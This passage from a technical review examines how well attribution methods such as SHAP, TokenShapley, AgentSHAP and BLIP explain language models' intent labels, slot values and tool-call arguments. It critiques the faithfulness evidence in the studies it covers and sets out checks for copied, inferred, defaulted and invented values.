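Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya conclude that models can classify well and still do poorly on plausibility and faithfulness. The figures support the claim about plausibility. Requests have only three or four marked words on average, so choosing five words rules out a perfect F1 but still allows a score of 0.8 or more.

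The evidence of poor faithfulness is much weaker. On SNIPS, removing the five words lowered the probability of the intent by about 0.7, and keeping only those words barely lowered it. Both are usually read as good results, but they are easy to get on short requests. "Book a table at the top-rated pub in Garner" has nine words, so five words are more than half of it, and the study has no comparison with five random words.

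Training BERT to focus on the marked words made its integrated gradients explanations match those words more closely, raising F1 by 0.02 to 0.03. The explanations did not become clearly more faithful, because sufficiency improved slightly but comprehensiveness fell from 0.49 to 0.45 on ATIS and from 0.68 to 0.63 on SNIPS.

In a tool call, the intent corresponds roughly to the choice of function, and the slots to its arguments. In "Show me the flights from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles on Thursday", the marking program leaves out the city names because other cities would not change the intent, but those names are the most important words for the origin and destination fields. The study is therefore a fair guide to explaining why a model called a flight search, but its marked words would be the wrong standard for explaining the values the model put in the fields.

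### Where a value begins and ends

In *Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to a task closer to slot filling. Their models find 13 kinds of entity, such as allergens and sites of skin lesions, in Chinese texts about atopic dermatitis. Each model labels every token as the beginning of an entity, inside an entity or outside any entity. The dataset has 1,219 samples and 5,521 entities.

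Li and colleagues' study was motivated by their claim that explanations are unreliable at the edges of entities. Their experiments measure how much of the score falls on an entity's first and last tokens, which doesn't test that claim directly. The median score of these boundary tokens was 0.65 times that of the other tokens with LIME and 1.00 times with SHAP. The researchers treat the higher figure as better boundary awareness, but nobody knows how much the models relied on those tokens.

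After small changes to the input, the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for SHAP, so the two were about equally stable. On a separate robustness test, SHAP and a combination of the two methods both scored 0.992. That test added random noise to the explanation scores, so it doesn't measure how they would change if a doctor worded a note differently. Adding explanation signals to the training of five models raised their F1 on entities by 0.01 to 0.41 points.

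A generative model doesn't mark the edges of a value in the input, but it does have to decide when the value ends. If it writes city = "Palm" for a customer in Palm Coast, the error lies in the closing quotation mark. The best target is then a contrastive one:

$$\log P(\text{closing quotation mark} \mid \text{“Palm”}) - \log P(\text{“ Coast”} \mid \text{“Palm”})$$

Both probabilities also depend on the prompt and the earlier output. Scores for the complete value would mix the evidence for this decision with the evidence for choosing the city.

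### Tracing a number or a name

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces single tokens of an answer, such as numbers, years and names, back to the text the model read. Explaining a field requires this level of detail, but the method provides it without running the language model on altered inputs. For each token in the source text, it stores an embedding of the words before that token in the sentence. To explain an output token, it finds the stored positions whose preceding words most resemble the text before the output token. It then uses Shapley values to divide credit among the source tokens according to how much each helps this lookup reach the right answer.

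Suppose the source mentions "Friday" twice and "Thursday" once, and the model writes "Friday". The closest match is the first "Friday", followed by "Thursday" and then the second "Friday". The experiments use only the closest match, so a set of source tokens succeeds if its closest match is "Friday". The first "Friday" gets 0.83, "Thursday" −0.17 and the second "Friday" 0.33.

These scores describe the lookup, which may work differently from the language model. A source token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the output token. If a customer writes "tomorrow" and the model fills in a date, "tomorrow" can't get a positive score. The text stored for a number also leaves out the words that follow it, so in "4 nights on Friday for 4 people", each 4 is stored without the word that shows what it means.

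The method works well at finding the passage that words in an answer were copied from. It was tested on answers whose key words people had traced to particular passages. Using Llama-3-8B, it found the right passage 92.5% of the time on the QuoteSum dataset, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal states. On a second, smaller dataset, the figures were 82.2% and 70.8%.

In the test closest to a tool call, the model had to return the value stored under a random key, much as an agent might copy an identifier from an earlier result. TokenShapley traced every value correctly, as did ContextCite with 64 masks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that plain text matching would do the same.

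All these tests check whether the method finds the correct source, not whether the model used it. A test on news summaries comes closer to measuring use, because it removes the sentences the method chose and measures how far the log-probability of the summary falls. With Llama-3, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for ContextCite, which has an advantage because it was designed to predict such changes.

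A correct source can also get a low score when the model can answer from memory. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared rankings of the same passages before and after fine-tuning taught models what the passages contained. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement for Llama 3 8B was between 0.36 and 0.43 with TokenShapley, ContextCite and two other methods. A lower score is correct if the fine-tuned model can now answer without the passage, though Trinh and colleagues call such changes unfaithful because the passages still support the answer. A low score alone doesn't show whether a passage was irrelevant or the model could answer without it.

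### Scoring whole tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats the tools available to an agent as the features. It runs the agent with different sets of tools, then uses embeddings to measure how closely each response resembles the original. With eight tools, it tests about 130 of the 256 possible sets.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and up to eight tools from API-Bank, a benchmark of working tools. With four unrelated tools added to the three main ones, the tool needed for the question scored 0.53 on average and ranked first for six of seven prompts. The unrelated tools averaged 0.07. In another test, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered similarity to the original response by 0.67, while removing the lowest-scoring tool lowered it by 0.05.

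The second result is weak evidence of faithfulness because the scores already include the effect of removing each tool, measured in the same way. Most of the prompts were also easy, such as a sum that called for the calculator.

AgentSHAP doesn't explain tool arguments. If an agent should calculate (5 + 6) × 3 but sends the calculator (5 + 6) × 2, the calculator can still get the highest score, because AgentSHAP compares each new response with the agent's original wrong answer. One could adapt the method to a single field by recording only whether that field keeps its value. If a booking ID came from an earlier search, the search tool would then get a high score for that field.

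### Checking whether a passage is enough

A more direct way to check a value is to give the model only the passage that supposedly supports it and see whether it writes the same value. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) calls a passage that passes this test verifiable provenance. In one application, which is close to JSON extraction, journalists needed the names of officers who had used force. The names came from police files that could run to dozens of pages, and the journalists wanted to check each name without reading the whole file.

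The obvious shortcut is to ask the model which sentences it used, which Lin and colleagues tried on five sets of 500 questions about documents. The cited sentences failed to reproduce the answer in 26% of cases for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. Lin and colleagues summarize the failure rate as roughly half, but only the Gemini figure is close to that. All three models are older, so newer ones may cite their sources better.

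Their own method, BLIP, searches for a passage that passes:

1. Divide the document into 20 blocks and rank them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer.
2. Find a set of top-ranked blocks that reproduces the answer.
3. Delete sentences from those blocks for as long as the answer stays the same.

The result is minimal, meaning that removing any remaining sentence changes the answer. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, good versions of the search kept less than 4% of the text and took about 8 seconds. They cost 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as asking the original question. The method needs no probabilities, so it works with services that return only text. It also handles repeated evidence better than leave-one-out, since it would keep one of two messages that mention "Paris".

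A passage that is enough on its own may still leave out something the model used. If BLIP worked on words instead of sentences, it would probably reduce the booking request to "Friday" and leave out "Move … to", although those words matter when the request names both days.

Adding text to a sufficient passage can make it insufficient. In the same example, "my Thursday booking Friday" makes "Friday" less likely than not. In tests on three sets of questions, 6% to 12% of passages enlarged in this way were insufficient, depending on the model.

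A passage can reproduce the right answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues describe a search for a paper's publication year that returned an entry in its reference list for a different paper from the same year. Similarly, if a question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone could give the same answer. People still have to read the passage to catch such cases.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) treats a causal link between the cited text and the answer as a basic condition for a faithful citation. Reproducing the answer from the passage doesn't show that the passage influenced the answer in the original run. When a model reports its own sources, it can omit one that influenced the answer or name one that didn't. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes these two errors, and BLIP's check could miss both.

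### Copied, inferred, defaulted and invented values

How much a reviewer can learn from an attribution map depends on how the value arose. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort tool-call arguments by where their values can be found. Some values match text in the conversation, exactly or after a change of format, and some match a default in the schema. Others match neither, so the model may have inferred them or made them up. The table shows what to expect when only the conversation, including tool results, can receive attribution scores.

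| Origin | Example | Likely scores | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | A vehicle ID from a search result | High for the ID in the result | Replace the ID and see whether the field follows |
| Inferred | A hotel's star rating, worked out from three messages | High for several messages | Remove the messages separately and together |
| Defaulted | guests = 2, which the customer never mentioned | Close to zero in total | Change the default in the schema |
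| Invented | A phone number that nobody gave | High for words such as "call me back" | Look for evidence that supports the number |

For a copied value, the map can point to the exact place in the source if the program scores everything the model read. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the correct vehicle ID begins 2,946 characters into a search result. A program that kept only the first 1,000 characters would attribute the value to something else. Even with the full text, the map can't show that the model copied the right ID. If the result lists eight cars and the model copies the wrong car's ID, that ID will still get the highest score.

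Inferred values are common in dialogue. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Explanation for Dialogue State Tracking*, found that nearly 40% of the examples in three standard datasets need information from more than one turn. In one conversation, the value stars = 5 depends on the user's choice of the discounted hotel, an earlier turn that identifies it as the York Hotel, and another that gives that hotel five stars.

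If the model needs all three facts to infer the rating, SHAP would give each fact a third of the credit. It would split the credit the same way among three messages that each stated the rating outright. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, because removing one fact loses the rating in the first, while removing one message changes nothing in the second. Neither method shows the reasoning that connects the facts. Xu and colleagues also trained their model to write an explanation, but the model writes it after the value, so the explanation can't have influenced the value.

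When the model uses the schema's default, the value is about as likely without the customer's message as with it, so the attribution scores have little to divide. The same happens when the model answers from memory or habitually writes a particular value. Changing the default from 2 to 3 can distinguish these cases, because the field should change to 3 only if the model relied on the schema. BLIP would also be useful here, because its search could delete the customer's entire message without changing the value if the schema stayed in place.

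Invented values are the most likely to mislead. If a customer writes "call me back" and the model makes up a phone number, those words may well have led it to fill in the field. Their high score would then be faithful, even though they contain no evidence for the number. An inferred value can produce a similar map, with high scores on related words and no exact match, so the reviewer has to judge whether the highlighted words are enough to determine the value.

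A value with no matching source isn't necessarily wrong. In FC-RewardBench, a set of single requests with correct and incorrect tool calls, 77% of default values were correct, compared with 75% of values visible in the conversation. In a set of financial tool calls, 45% of the values with no match were correct, compared with 97.5% of visible ones. Half of those calls contained errors introduced on purpose for the benchmark, so the 45% isn't an estimate of how often real agents are right.

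Ma and colleagues tested language models that judge whether a proposed tool argument is correct. At thresholds where each judge accepted 80% of all correct values, the seven judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, even though the defaults were in the schema the judges had read.

By contrast, showing the judges matching text led most of them to accept many wrong values. In one test, four judges saw the text around 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the full history. Three of them accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, while the largest judge accepted only 2. The study didn't test people, but an attribution map for a wrongly copied value highlights the same kind of matching text, so a human reviewer could make the same mistake.

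*SAP* (2026) labels every argument in its synthetic tool conversations with one of five kinds of source, including the output of an earlier call. These labels could help measure how often attribution methods find the right source. However, they record how the program built each conversation, and a different model might fill in the same argument for another reason. A test would therefore also need to change the labelled source and check that the argument's value changes to match.

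Ma and colleagues improved the judges' performance by giving them a written reference. A separate model read the full history without seeing the proposed value, then wrote down what the value should be and where it came from. In a test where the judges could see a wrong value but not the source of the right one, the reference raised their AUC from 0.49 or lower, no better than chance, to at least 0.984. A reviewer could likewise work out the value from the conversation before looking at the model's answer or the attribution map.
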